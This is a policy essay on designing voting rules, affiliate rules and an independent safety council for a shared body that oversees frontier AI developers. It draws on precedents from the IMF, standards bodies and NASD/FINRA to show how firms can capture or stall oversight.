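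A member with a veto can also block a decision without voting against it. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in contributions. The increase would not change the American share of the votes, but it cannot take effect until members with 85 per cent of the contributions consent in writing (IMF, 2025). The United States needs Congress's authorisation to consent. The Biden and Trump administrations both asked for it, but Congress had not passed the legislation by December 2025.

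The IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline for consent, by another six months in November 2025 and later to 15 November 2026 (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). A month before that date, the US Treasury was still working to secure approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The old contributions stayed in force in the meantime. The previous increase was agreed in 2010 but took effect only in 2016, and the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes much of that delay to Washington too.

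Inaction works as a veto here because the threshold is a share of all members' votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A safety body could instead set the threshold as a share of the votes cast. If firm A then ignored a ballot, the other four firms in the capped example would have 50 votes, and B and C could reach two thirds with their combined 35. A would have to vote no openly to stop them. The quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, would have to be low enough that A could not block the ballot by staying away.

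The IMF requires 85 per cent of the votes only for some decisions. Most daily business, including loans, needs half of the votes, and an IMF table of special majorities lists 70 per cent for suspending a member's voting rights. The United States cannot block either kind of decision alone. A safety body could reserve its highest threshold for changes to its constitution and use a lower one for tests and penalties.

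### The five firms at higher quotas

With a cap of 25, firms A to E have 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 votes, or 75 in all. They can form $2^5=32$ coalitions, counting the empty one. At a quota of two thirds, a coalition needs 50 votes, so it can leave out firms with at most 25 votes in total. Ten coalitions win: the full group, the five that leave out a single firm, and the four that leave out B and E, C and D, C and E, or D and E. At three quarters, a coalition needs 57 votes and can leave out at most 18. Only five win: the full group, the three that leave out just C, D or E, and the coalition of A, B and C.

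| Quota | Votes needed | Winning coalitions, out of 32 | Firms with a veto | Who can overrule A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 38 | 16 | None | B and C, with D or E |
| At least two thirds | 50 | 10 | None | B, C, D and E together |
| More than two thirds | 51 | 7 | A | Nobody |
| At least three quarters | 57 | 5 | A and B | Nobody |

Under a simple majority, A can pass a rule with B or C alone, against the wishes of the other three. A two-thirds quota prevents this, because no two firms together have the 50 votes it requires. Every rule then needs the support of at least three of the five firms, which makes it harder for two large developers to write rules that suit only themselves.

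The drawback is that every other firm must now vote together to overrule A. A has no formal veto, but it can block a proposal with the help of any one firm, including E, which pays 5 per cent of the dues. E might want little in return for its support, perhaps discounted access to A's models.

A is also at the limit, since 25 is exactly a third of 75. Changing "at least two thirds" to "more than two thirds" would give A a veto. A would also gain a veto if E left, because it would then hold 25 of 70 votes, or 36 per cent. Drafters can avoid the second problem by writing the cap as a percentage of the votes that remain and recalculating it whenever a member joins or leaves.

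A three-quarters threshold protects A and B from rivals who want to delay their models for commercial reasons. But it also prevents the body from acting against either of these firms, its two largest members, so the body can impose its rules only on C, D and E. That makes the threshold close to useless for a body meant to oversee the leading firm.

The sociologist James Coleman measured a body's power to act as the fraction of coalitions that can pass a proposal. In the example, this fraction falls from 50 per cent under a simple majority to 31 per cent at two thirds and 16 per cent at three quarters. It falls faster in large bodies. Petróczy finds that a 60 per cent quota at the IMF would leave only about 20 per cent of coalitions able to pass a decision. Like the Banzhaf index, this measure describes the rules and does not predict actual votes.

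An index of voting power can fail to show a veto. Petróczy calculates that the American share of Banzhaf power falls from 23.3 per cent at a quota of 50 per cent to 2.9 per cent at 85 per cent, level with Japan, China and Germany. At the higher quota almost every large member has to agree, so each is critical to nearly the same coalitions, but only the United States can block alone. In the five-firm example, raising the quota to three quarters gives A a veto but lowers its index from 38 to 33 per cent. Anyone comparing draft bylaws should therefore check whether any member can block alone, as well as the index.

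### Halting and resuming a release

A high quota favors whatever outcome applies when a vote fails. Requiring three quarters of the votes to pass a safety rule helps the firms that resist it, while requiring three quarters to relax or waive an existing rule helps keep that rule in place.

Suppose testers find a fault in A's next model, and A wants to release it anyway. If the release goes ahead unless two thirds of the votes are for a halt, all four other firms must vote to stop it, so A needs only one ally. If the release instead requires approval by the same two-thirds quota, A must find 25 votes elsewhere, and two competitors, B and C, can block it by themselves.

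The body can set one quota, $h$, for halting a release and another, $r$, for resuming it. When members with a share $h$ vote for a halt, their opponents have at most $1-h$. The opponents cannot undo the halt at once if $r>1-h$, or

$$h+r>1.$$

If a third of the votes can halt a release and half can resume it, B and E could halt A's model and the other three firms could resume its release the same day. Requiring a simple majority to halt and two thirds to resume would work better. If B, C and E halt the model with 40 votes, A and D have 35 and need 15 more to resume. C has exactly 15, so a new test result that satisfies C would be enough.

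A low quota for halting makes it easier for A's rivals to abuse halts. To limit this, the body could require members to name the fault when they vote for a halt, and lift the halt automatically once independent testers confirm that A has fixed it. The rivals could still start a halt for selfish reasons, but they could not prolong it by refusing to vote. This would be better than having each halt lapse after a few weeks unless members renew it, because A could then wait for the lapse instead of fixing the fault.

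Asymmetric quotas also give firms a reason to disguise what a proposal does. A firm that wants an easier test may call the change an update and argue that the lower quota applies. Someone other than the firm has to decide which quota applies, and applying the higher one in doubtful cases would make the disguise less useful. A more serious problem is that a bad rule becomes as hard to remove as a good one. The first test for a new capability will often be poor, so the body needs a way to correct technical errors without a supermajority. Perhaps its testers could change a test when the leading firm and an independent reviewer agree that it measures the wrong thing.

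### The default as a bargaining position

Defaults affect successful votes as well as failed ones, because members compare each proposal with what they will get if it fails. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled this in 1978 with an agenda setter, who makes a proposal that others can only accept or reject.

In a simple example, a rule's strictness runs from 0, where a developer can release anything, to 100, where it can release nothing. The deciding voter, the member whose support takes a proposal over the quota, prefers a strictness of 60 and likes a rule less the further it is from 60. The leading firm writes the proposal and wants 30.

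If the default is 20, rejecting the proposal would leave the deciding voter 40 points from its preferred rule, so the voter will accept an offer of 30 from the firm, which is only 30 points away. If the default is 80, rejection would leave the voter 20 points from its preferred rule, so it will accept nothing below 40 and the firm has to offer 40. At exactly 40 the voter is indifferent, so a careful firm would offer slightly more. Moving the default from 20 to 80 makes the final rule 10 points stricter.

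An even stricter default would weaken the rule again. At 100, the voter is 40 points from its preference, as it was at 20, and the firm gets 30. For any default $d$, the result is

$$x = \max\bigl(30,\; 60-|60-d|\bigr).$$

The result reaches 60 only when the default is 60. A default of 100 is a weak threat because the deciding voter does not want it either, and the firm can exploit this. If the default is 45, it stays at 45 because the firm will not propose anything stricter and the voter will not accept anything weaker.

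Raising the quota for relaxing a rule helps because it makes a stricter member the deciding voter. If that member prefers 70 and the default is 80, it will accept nothing below 60, so the firm must offer 60 instead of 40.

The firm's advantage in this model comes from its sole right to write proposals. If other members can amend its draft, and a simple majority decides, somebody can propose 60 and defeat anything the firm offers. The right to amend is therefore a simple protection, but it works only if somebody else knows enough to use it. Members that have never trained a model at the frontier may struggle to write a workable test for one, so the body needs technical staff who can draft an alternative. The model also assumes that strictness can be measured on a single scale and that the firm knows what the deciding voter wants. If the firm guesses wrong, it will lose the vote and the default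 will apply.

### Choosing a default

Most organisations keep the old rule when a proposal fails, as the IMF has done with its contributions. Firms can plan around this default, and nobody can weaken a rule by causing a deadlock. But a test written for last year's AI models may miss what this year's can do, so a rule that began at 60 on the scale may be worth only 20 a year later. A leading firm that wants 30 can then propose 30 and have it accepted as an improvement on 20. A new body has no old rule on most questions, so the default on those is unrestricted release.

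The body could apply the strictest proposal on the table whenever members fail to agree. The leading firm would then gain nothing by stalling and would have a reason to negotiate quickly. But its rivals would have a reason to stall, since any of them could propose an extremely strict rule and wait for it to take effect. To discourage this, the bylaws could require such a proposal to have the backing of a third of the votes and to bind the firms that support it. Binding those firms is a weak safeguard if the rule applies only above a level of capability that the leader alone has reached. Proposals may also be hard to rank by strictness, for example if one requires longer testing and another requires tighter security.

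If the safety council decides when the members cannot, the default can be different for each question. When everyone expects the council to choose about 60, the firm cannot get the deciding voter to accept much less than 60. This is the strongest argument for a council default, but it depends on the council being competent and hard to influence. Members will lobby the council instead of negotiating with each other. If the council tends to split the difference between their last offers, each side will exaggerate its offer. The body could counter this by making the council choose one of the final proposals unchanged, so an extreme offer would probably lose.

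A council can also fail to decide, so it too needs a deadline and a default outcome. If a model has an unresolved fault, a reasonable default is to delay its release until the testers have finished, with a fixed limit on their time. For questions such as dues and membership, keeping the existing rule is a better default, because a few months' delay is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the body.

### Double majorities and deadlock

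A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, most proposals need the support of 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Small states have the same weight as large ones in the first count but less in the second. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reports that campaigners have long wanted a similar rule for those institutions' major decisions, to give developing countries more influence.

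In the capped five-firm example, a double majority might require more than half of the votes and at least three of the five firms. A could no longer pass a rule with B or C alone, so there would be 14 winning coalitions instead of 16. But the second requirement would not make it easier to overrule A. Adding a requirement can never remove a veto, because a firm that could block a proposal under the first requirement still can. The IMF uses a double majority to amend its articles, and the United States has a veto there too.

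A separate EU clause does weaken large members. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot do it alone, although together they have far more than 35 per cent of the population. A safety body could adopt a similar clause under which any proposal supported by four of the five firms passes, however many votes those four hold. That would remove A's veto even without a cap, but A's four rivals could then delay its model for their own benefit.

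The second count could instead be taken in the safety council. Requiring both the members and the council to approve any relaxation of a safety rule would protect the rule from a deal among the firms. A halt should not need both approvals, because the model would then be released if either group hesitated. The council should be able to halt a release alone and to quickly review any halt the members impose.

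Every additional approval takes time, and the lead among frontier developers can change within weeks. A three-month lead could disappear halfway through one of the IMF's six-month extensions. By the time a slow body agreed on a rule for a particular model, that model might already have been replaced.

A shared safety body can avoid voting on each new model by writing rules that adjust automatically. For instance, it could require a full security test whenever a model passes a stated score on a set of hacking tasks. It could also let the council tighten a test within days and give members a month to reverse the change by a two-thirds vote. The council would sometimes mistakenly delay a harmless model, so the developer would need a fast appeal. The stricter test should stay in force during the appeal, because a developer can release a delayed model later but cannot recall one that people have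 downloaded.

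## Who counts as a separate member

All of these voting rules depend on members deciding for themselves how to vote. In the capped five-firm example, suppose C and D depend on A, perhaps because A owns part of one and sells computing power to the other. If both vote as A wishes, the three have 50 of the 75 votes, which is exactly two thirds. A can then pass anything under a two-thirds quota, and B and E have no power.

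Giving every firm one vote makes this worse. A, C and D would still hold three of the five votes, and a tiny company that depended on A would give A the same extra vote as a large one. A vote cap therefore needs an affiliate rule, which sets out when the body treats two members as one. Technical standards bodies have dealt with this problem for decades and have sometimes handled it badly.

### Steel conduit and the National Electrical Code

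The National Fire Protection Association, a private American organisation, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments copy into law. In 1980 its members had to decide whether the code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit at the time was steel. Plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes when it burned, but one of the association's expert panels had approved the proposal.

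Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to approve plastic electrical conduit, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The largest producer, Allied Tube, recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and directed them at the meeting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, the vote would have been about 164 against the proposal and 390 for it.

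The association did have safeguards. In the appeals court's decision, *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, Judge Lumbard (1987) notes that no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats on an expert panel. But whoever came to the meeting made the final decision, and no such limit applied there. New members also had to wait 30 days before voting, which ended up hurting the victim, the plastic manufacturer. It learned only around 18 April that its opponents could move to send the proposal back to the panel, too late to sign up the five more voters it needed to win at the May meeting.

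The association's board let the result stand because the steel group had circumvented the rules without violating them. A jury later found that Allied had acted partly from a belief that plastic was unsafe, but had still subverted the process. It awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which antitrust law then triples. The Supreme Court held in June 1988 that obeying the association's rules did not protect Allied from liability. By then the association had approved plastic conduit, first for low buildings in its 1984 code and then for all buildings in 1987. The remedy took eight years, and an AI model would be obsolete well before then.

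### Consultants in the IEEE 802.20 group

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes many of the standards for computer networks. Members of its networking groups usually vote as individuals, regardless of their employer. This is a reasonable way to get engineers to use their own judgement, but it also lets a company gain votes by paying more people to attend.

The IEEE's 802.20 group was writing a standard for mobile broadband. In January 2006, an Intel engineer complained that at least 20 consultants were voting as a block for the chip maker Qualcomm, IT World Canada reported. The group's chairman also disclosed that he was a consultant for Qualcomm. Qualcomm said the group had followed the IEEE's guidelines. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* reports that Qualcomm accused Intel and Motorola of stalling because they backed a competing technology,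 WiMAX. The engineer's complaint and Qualcomm's accusation could both have been justified.

That May, the IEEE warned participants in a memo that their disclosures of who they worked for had been "materially incomplete" and that the group had become dominated (reproduced in Mills, 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*). It suspended the group in June. In September, it decided to replace all the officers and dissolve the groups that handled ballots, according to Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward*. It also put the group under supervisors without a conflict of interest. In its *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*, the IEEE told them to look for deliberate attempts to block a standard as well as attempts to force one through. A safety body needs the same instruction, because rivals might form a bloc to delay the leading firm's models.

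Stricter disclosure came first, but concerns about dominance continued, and in July 2007 the supervisors also gave each company or other organisation a single vote. A committee decided who belonged to which organisation, using members' declarations and any other information it had. The group then sent a new draft to ballot without a dissenting vote, according to the IEEE announcement *IEEE Modifies Balloting Procedures In IEEE 802.20™ Mobile Broadband Wireless Working Group* in Wireless Design Online. The IEEE had approved the standard by June 2008. By then the group also had neutral officers and new technical proposals, so the progress can't all be credited to the voting rule.

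Once the 802.20 standard was finished, some members wanted to go back from voting by organisation to voting as individuals. A colleague suggested first declaring that nobody dominated the group any longer. A participant who signed himself Bob (2008) replied, in *need UC-EC second for Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights*, that nobody could know this, because the original investigation had relied on how individuals voted and counting votes by organisation had removed that evidence. A safety body that merges votes should therefore record how each person or firm would have voted separately.

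### New members in the OOXML ballots

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), countries vote through their national standards bodies. In December 2006 an industry association submitted Office Open XML (OOXML), a document format that Microsoft had developed. To pass, it needed two thirds of the votes cast by participating members of the responsible committee, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be against it. Abstentions did not count.

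The format failed both tests when the first ballot closed on 2 September 2007. According to ISO's announcement in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), 53 per cent of participating members' votes were in favour, and 26 per cent of all votes were against. But the membership had changed a good deal before the ballot. Updegrove (2007), in *P Country Upgrades Continue*, counted eleven countries that had upgraded to participating status at the last minute. A subcommittee on document formats had grown from 23 members to 48 in under a year. Updegrove, a lawyer, was a critic of OOXML, but the counts are easy to check against membership lists. eWeek reported that 23 companies, all Microsoft partners, joined Sweden's national body before its vote.

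After the format failed its first vote, delegates met in February 2008 to work through about a thousand issues, and ISO's rules then allowed countries 30 days to change their votes. Participating members now voted 24 to 8 in favour, with nine abstentions, according to BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval*. Negative votes fell to 14 per cent of all votes. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but Quality Digest's *ISO and IEC members OK DIS 29500* (2008) reported in August that the appeals had failed.

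Whether the late upgrades decided the result depends on how those countries voted in March 2008. Removing nine yes votes from the 24 leaves 15 to 8, or 65 per cent, just short of two thirds. So the upgrades were decisive only if at least nine of the eleven countries voted yes and none voted no. With ten voting yes and one no, the remaining countries would have split 14 to 7, exactly the two thirds required. The upgrades had also not won the first ballot, and ISO (2008) attributes the change to countries that were satisfied with the revisions. Microsoft stressed in *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) that 86 per cent of all voting countries were in favour. A country whose government uses Microsoft Office also has a good reason to care about its file format.

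The new members' later behaviour is stronger evidence that many had joined for a single vote. BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007) found that Poland was the only new member to vote yes or no in the subcommittee's next three ballots, which were on other subjects. Colombia abstained twice, and the rest did not vote at all. These absences hampered the subcommittee's other work because its ballots needed a minimum turnout. A safety body could suspend the vote of any member that misses two ballots in a row and exclude suspended members from the quorum calculation.

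### Rules for affiliates and new members

The IEEE's rules for the 802.20 group give two definitions of an affiliate. Under the first, which is based on ownership, a parent controls a company if it owns more than half of the voting shares, or a non-profit if it can appoint more than half of the board. The second is based on support. In its letter to members, the IEEE treated people as affiliated with anyone who supported their participation financially or materially, directly or indirectly, so a consultant could have several affiliations.

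Members had to name all of their affiliations and the ultimate parent of each, and the IEEE published the answers. A member who gave a misleading answer would lose membership of the group, and colleagues with the same affiliation could lose privileges too. A confidentiality agreement did not excuse members from disclosing an affiliation. That rule would matter a great deal in AI, where a consultant may have promised a developer not to reveal that it is a client. But the IEEE's definition would not cover a voter whose savings are mostly in the leading firm's shares, so a safety body should ask about investments as well as pay.

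Counting affiliates as one member can still leave the lead firm with a veto, so a body with fewer separate firms has more need of voters from outside the industry. If the body treats A, C and D as one member with a cap of 25 votes, while B has 20 and E has 5, A's group holds half of the 50 votes and keeps its veto. Adding 25 votes for independents would reduce the group's share to a third, and B and the independents could then overrule it by a simple majority, with 45 of 75 votes.

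Waiting periods have a different weakness, as the plastic manufacturer found. A company that plans an ambush can enrol its voters early, while its target may hear about the fight too late. A better rule would fix the list of voters on the day someone files a proposal. Anyone who joined later could comment but not vote. The body would also have to treat a major amendment as a new proposal, or a firm could file something harmless, enrol its friends and then rewrite it. For an urgent vote on a dangerous model, the voters would be those who were members the day before the testers reported the fault.

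### ANSI's limit of one third

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that develop American National Standards. The January 2025 edition of its rules forbids any individual, organisation or interest category from dominating the process, so it covers groups of companies as well as single firms (ANSI, 2025). It defines dominance as authority or influence that comes from "superior leverage, strength, or representation" and prevents fair consideration of other views.

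A standards developer checks for balance by sorting voters into categories, including at least producers, users and general interest where appropriate. It can add others, such as insurers, labour, regulators and testing laboratories. Under ANSI's historical criteria, no category may have more than a third of the voters on a safety standard, or a majority on any other standard. Consultants usually count in the category of the employer or sponsor they represent, and voters must disclose funding that might affect their classification. The general interest category is only for people who do not fit another one, and a developer may not invent categories to get around these limits.

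This limit works well with a two-thirds quota, which ANSI gives as an example of a suitable approval rule. Producers with exactly a third of the votes can't block a proposal even if they all vote together, but they can if one other member joins them.

SAFA would fall far short of this standard if only its founders voted. All three are producers, so the body would need at least six other voters to bring their share down to a third. ANSI's rules would not bind SAFA unless it wanted ANSI's approval for its standards, but they are evidence that such a limit is practical.

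In some respects, the rules are weaker than they look. ANSI can approve a different formula for balance, and if a committee is unbalanced under the historical criterion, the developer has to look for more participants. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. That party might be a small company that buys its AI models from the firm it would be accusing, so a safety body should allow anonymous complaints and run its own checks.

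Categories also miss cases where a member in one category depends on a member in another. A company that builds a product on A's model counts as a user, not a producer, but it may not vote against A for fear of higher prices or lost access. If A controlled the producers' third of the votes and could also count on the users' third, it would have enough to pass anything. The Swedish companies in the OOXML dispute had this kind of relationship with Microsoft. The body therefore needs both limits on categories and an affiliate rule.

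### Investments and cloud contracts between AI firms

Frontier developers and their backers already have financial ties to one another. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Microsoft supplies computing power to OpenAI and said in October 2025 that it owned roughly 27 per cent of the company. A month later, it announced an investment in Anthropic too. Funding rounds and Anthropic's stock-market listing will have changed these holdings, so a safety body would have to ask for current figures.

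Under the IEEE's test of majority ownership, each of these firms would count as a separate member. A threshold of 25 per cent would have counted Microsoft and OpenAI as one member, based on the ownership figure from October 2025. A rule that covered any investment between members would group Google with Anthropic, Amazon with Anthropic, and Microsoft with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the body also combined groups that had a firm in common, all five firms would become a single member. Meta would then be the only other member of the Frontier Model Forum, and SAFA's three founders would share one vote.

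This would be absurd, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely. Owning a minority stake in a rival makes a firm less eager to hurt it, but may not make the two vote together. Suppose an investor owns a share $s$ of a rival developer. A delay to the developer's next model would reduce the developer's value by $L$ and bring the investor extra profits of $g$. The investor still gains from the delay if

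$$g > sL.$$

If a delay costs a firm $1 billion, an investor with a 15 per cent stake loses $150 million through its shares. The investor would still profit from the delay if it earned more than that from the customers it won.

A cloud contract can create more dependence than a shareholding. A developer that rents most of its computing power from one supplier cannot easily switch, and the supplier could hint that capacity might be short next year. The supplier also earns money when people use the developer's models, so it has a reason to vote for their release. The risk is smaller for a developer with several suppliers, as OpenAI and Anthropic now have. A sensible affiliate rule would therefore depend on how much of a member's computing power comes from another member and how long it would take to replace that supply.

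When ties between firms fall short of control, the body could limit their combined vote without counting them as one member. In the five-firm example, A, C and D could vote separately, but would have no more than 25 votes between them whenever they voted the same way. If all three supported a proposal that B and E opposed, the vote would tie at 25 each and the proposal would fail. If C sided with B and E instead, its 15 votes would count in full and the three would win by 40 to 25. C could still vote independently, but A would gain nothing from controlling C's vote. Someone would still have to decide which ties were strong enough for the joint limit. The IEEE gave that job to a committee, and a safety body should give it to a committee with no member firms on it.

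### Admission and the right to vote

If SAFA used the same threshold for voting as for testing models, the founders would be writing tests for competitors that had no say in them. SAFA could avoid this by setting a lower threshold for voting than for testing.

Suppose the body tests any model that scores at least 93 on the hypothetical index, which rises by 12 points a year. A developer at 85 would probably reach 93 in about eight months, soon enough for today's rules to affect it. The body could give a vote to every developer within a year of the threshold, meaning those that score at least 81. It would have to publish the threshold, adjust it by a fixed formula, and let a rejected applicant appeal to someone who does not work for a member. If existing members voted on each applicant, as they did in the Libra Association, they could exclude a firm that met every written condition.

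Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have a particularly good claim to a vote. Many of the usual controls don't suit them because they can't withdraw a model once people have copies, and a rule that relies on withdrawal could shut them out altogether. But a capability score is a poor test of who belongs in this group. A company can retrain a strong open model slightly and report nearly the same score, so hundreds of companies could qualify with copies of one model. The body should count only firms that trained a model themselves, and apply the affiliate rule to those too.

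Companies that deploy AI models see failures that developers miss, and they may have to pay for the damage. But they depend on their suppliers, which makes them weaker as voters, so the body could favour companies that buy from several developers or could switch quickly. Insurers might be even better, because an insurer that covers AI losses pays when a model causes harm and gains little from delaying a model without good reason, although it too may have a large developer as a client.

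Civil-society groups have the least commercial interest in the outcome, but many lack the staff to follow a technical dispute, and some receive money from AI companies or their investors. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that AI governance must be representative, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The poll is a good reason to include people from outside the industry, but it doesn't show which organisations should represent them. The body could use general funds to pay for technical advice to these groups, and require them to disclose their donors under the same rule as everyone else.

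Admitting all these voters one by one would make the balance between them depend on who recruited fastest. Fixed shares for each category would prevent this. If users have a third of the votes however many join, a hundred new users can't reduce civil society's share. A company could still try to fill a category with its allies, so each category should choose its voters from organisations that joined well before the election and have no disclosed tie to a developer.

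## Boards and safety councils

Voters from outside the industry can stop the firms from writing every rule alone. Somebody must also apply the rules to particular models, often within days and using confidential evidence, so a vote of all members is a poor way to do it. A shared body can give this work to its board, which runs the organisation and usually includes people from the member firms. It can also set up a safety council, a separate panel that has stated powers over safety decisions and includes no delegates from the firms.

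Seven rights distinguish a safety council from an advisory panel, though the two may look just alike because both have eminent members who meet regularly and write serious reports.

### The seven rights

| Right | Advisory panel | Council with power |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The firms | A nominating committee on which the firms are a minority |
| Who can remove them | The firms, at any time | The other council members, for stated misconduct |
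| Who sets the budget | The firms, every year | A formula that the firms cannot change at short notice |
| Who hires the staff | The firms, which lend their own employees | The council |
| What it may inspect | Whatever the developer offers | Any model or record that bears on a decision |
| What it may publish | Whatever the firms approve | Its findings, except dangerous details and trade secrets |
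| What it may block | Nothing | A release, or a relaxation of a safety rule |

Firms can make these rights nearly useless by withholding just one of them. A council that may block any release but sees only the developer's summary will rarely have grounds to block one. If it may inspect everything but has no engineers, it won't understand the training records. Engineers on loan from the leading firm would understand them, but they depend on that firm for promotion.

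Giving the firms the right to remove members is especially dangerous because they may never need to use it. Members who know that one unwelcome decision could end their appointment will think about that before each vote, and the minutes will show only that the council agreed with the firms.

A council can manage without the right to block more easily than without some of the other six rights, even though blocking looks like the most important. If the council can inspect a model and publish a failed test result, customers, insurers and legislators can act on it. On the Nasdaq stock market in 1994, publication alone changed dealers' behaviour within a day. If the founders refuse to grant all seven rights, it would be better to give up the right to block than the right to inspect or publish.

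### The missing odd eighths at Nasdaq

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, ran Nasdaq and also policed the dealers who traded there. These dealers, called market makers, quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Without odd eighths, the smallest possible spread is 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at the quoted prices would lose at least $250 to the spread, instead of $125.

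Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain why NASDAQ dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes, so tacit collusion remained possible. Newspapers reported this on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day.

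A later paper, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributes the pattern to preference trading rather than collusion. In preference trading, brokers send orders to a chosen dealer even if another is quoting a better price, so a dealer gains little by improving its quote. This could explain why wide spreads lasted, but it is harder to reconcile with spreads halving in a day.

Whichever explanation is right, academics drew attention to the pattern, rather than the NASD, which ran the market and had a duty to police it. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that representatives of big brokerage firms dominated the NASD's 26-member board.

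The NASD commissioned a review from a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. In September 1995 the committee concluded that the NASD had done its regulatory work "professionally and reasonably", according to FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-84* (1995). But the committee called the combined job of running and policing a market "largely a mission impossible", the Roanoke Times reported.

The SEC was much harsher, announcing in August 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal securities law (SEC 1996). The NASD accepted a formal censure without admitting or denying the findings. One section of the SEC's report covered the "undue influence" of market makers in regulation and how the NASD applied its membership criteria. Over more than eighteen months, SEC staff had reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and taken testimony from dozens of people. As planned,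 SAFA would have no public agency above it to investigate it this way.

### What the NASD reforms changed

The NASD reorganised in January 1996, before the SEC had finished its investigation. It became a parent company with two subsidiaries, Nasdaq to run the market and NASD Regulation to police the dealers. According to the SEC Historical Society, the reforms required boards with a majority from outside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *NASD Names Members of 3 New Boards* lists 10 members on the parent board, 27 on NASD Regulation's and 15 on Nasdaq's.

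The separation was only partial. Rudman's committee rejected some critics' call for Nasdaq to leave the parent altogether, partly because Nasdaq might lose the industry's expertise. The parent board could also review and reject its regulatory arm's actions, under rules in the Federal Register (1996). A safety council would have the same weakness if its decisions had to be ratified by a board of member firms.

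The new majority also depended on who counted as an outsider. The rules defined a "public" member as someone with no material business relationship with a broker, a dealer or the NASD. The "non-industry" category included public members and some others, so a non-industry majority could contain few members of the public. The Los Angeles Times' *NASD Board Selection Process Raises Questions* doubted that the selection process would produce directors as independent as Rudman's committee had envisaged. Some years later, an auditor whose reviews were part of the SEC settlement criticised the NASD for counting outside directors of brokerage firms as public members, even though the SEC had already said that they belonged with the industry.

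### Whether a majority of independents is enough

The NASD and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange merged in 2007 to form FINRA. Its board still has an outside majority, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare.

If all 22 vote and a proposal needs more than half, the public governors can pass one by themselves only if they are unanimous. The industry governors need one public governor to block a proposal and two to pass one. Absences make the majority weaker still. Suppose every industry governor attends, and each public governor has a 90 per cent chance of attending, independently of the others. The public governors outnumber the industry only when at least 11 of them are present, and the probability of that is

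$$0.9^{12}+12(0.9)^{11}(0.1)\approx 0.66.$$

The outside majority would therefore be missing from about a third of meetings. This is a worst case because it assumes the industry governors act as a bloc, and a small broker may disagree with a large bank. But three AI developers might well agree that testing takes too long. A safety body could require a majority of independents at every valid meeting, although they could then block a meeting by staying away.

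FINRA has a reputation for going easy on large firms, despite its outside majority. Kahn (2026) collects the complaints in *A FINRA for AI?*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG may not be neutral, because it advises law firms in securities cases, and a year is a short time to judge a new power. Bennett's criticism carries more weight because he ran enforcement himself.

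The critics also question the public governors themselves. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, warns in its *FINRA Governance Review* that FINRA's mission suffers if these governors are not independent enough. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a concern about "composition drift", in which the board keeps its public majority but the public members' conflicts of interest change and the board's attention moves away from the public.

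A majority of independent members can also be ineffective when none of them has a conflict of interest, because the majority matters only when the board votes. Staff decide which firm to examine, how thoroughly to investigate and which cases to drop, and the board may never hear about most of these decisions. An independent majority on an AI safety body would be similarly limited if staff on loan from the leading firm decided which test results the board saw. The majority is still worth having, but it secures only part of one right in the table.

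### Boards for AI

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, all of whom work for member firms. At least four have jobs in policy or public affairs. None could overrule the firms on the public's behalf without acting against their own employer. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, enough to pay three good AI engineers for a year at Thomas's estimate of roughly $1 million each.

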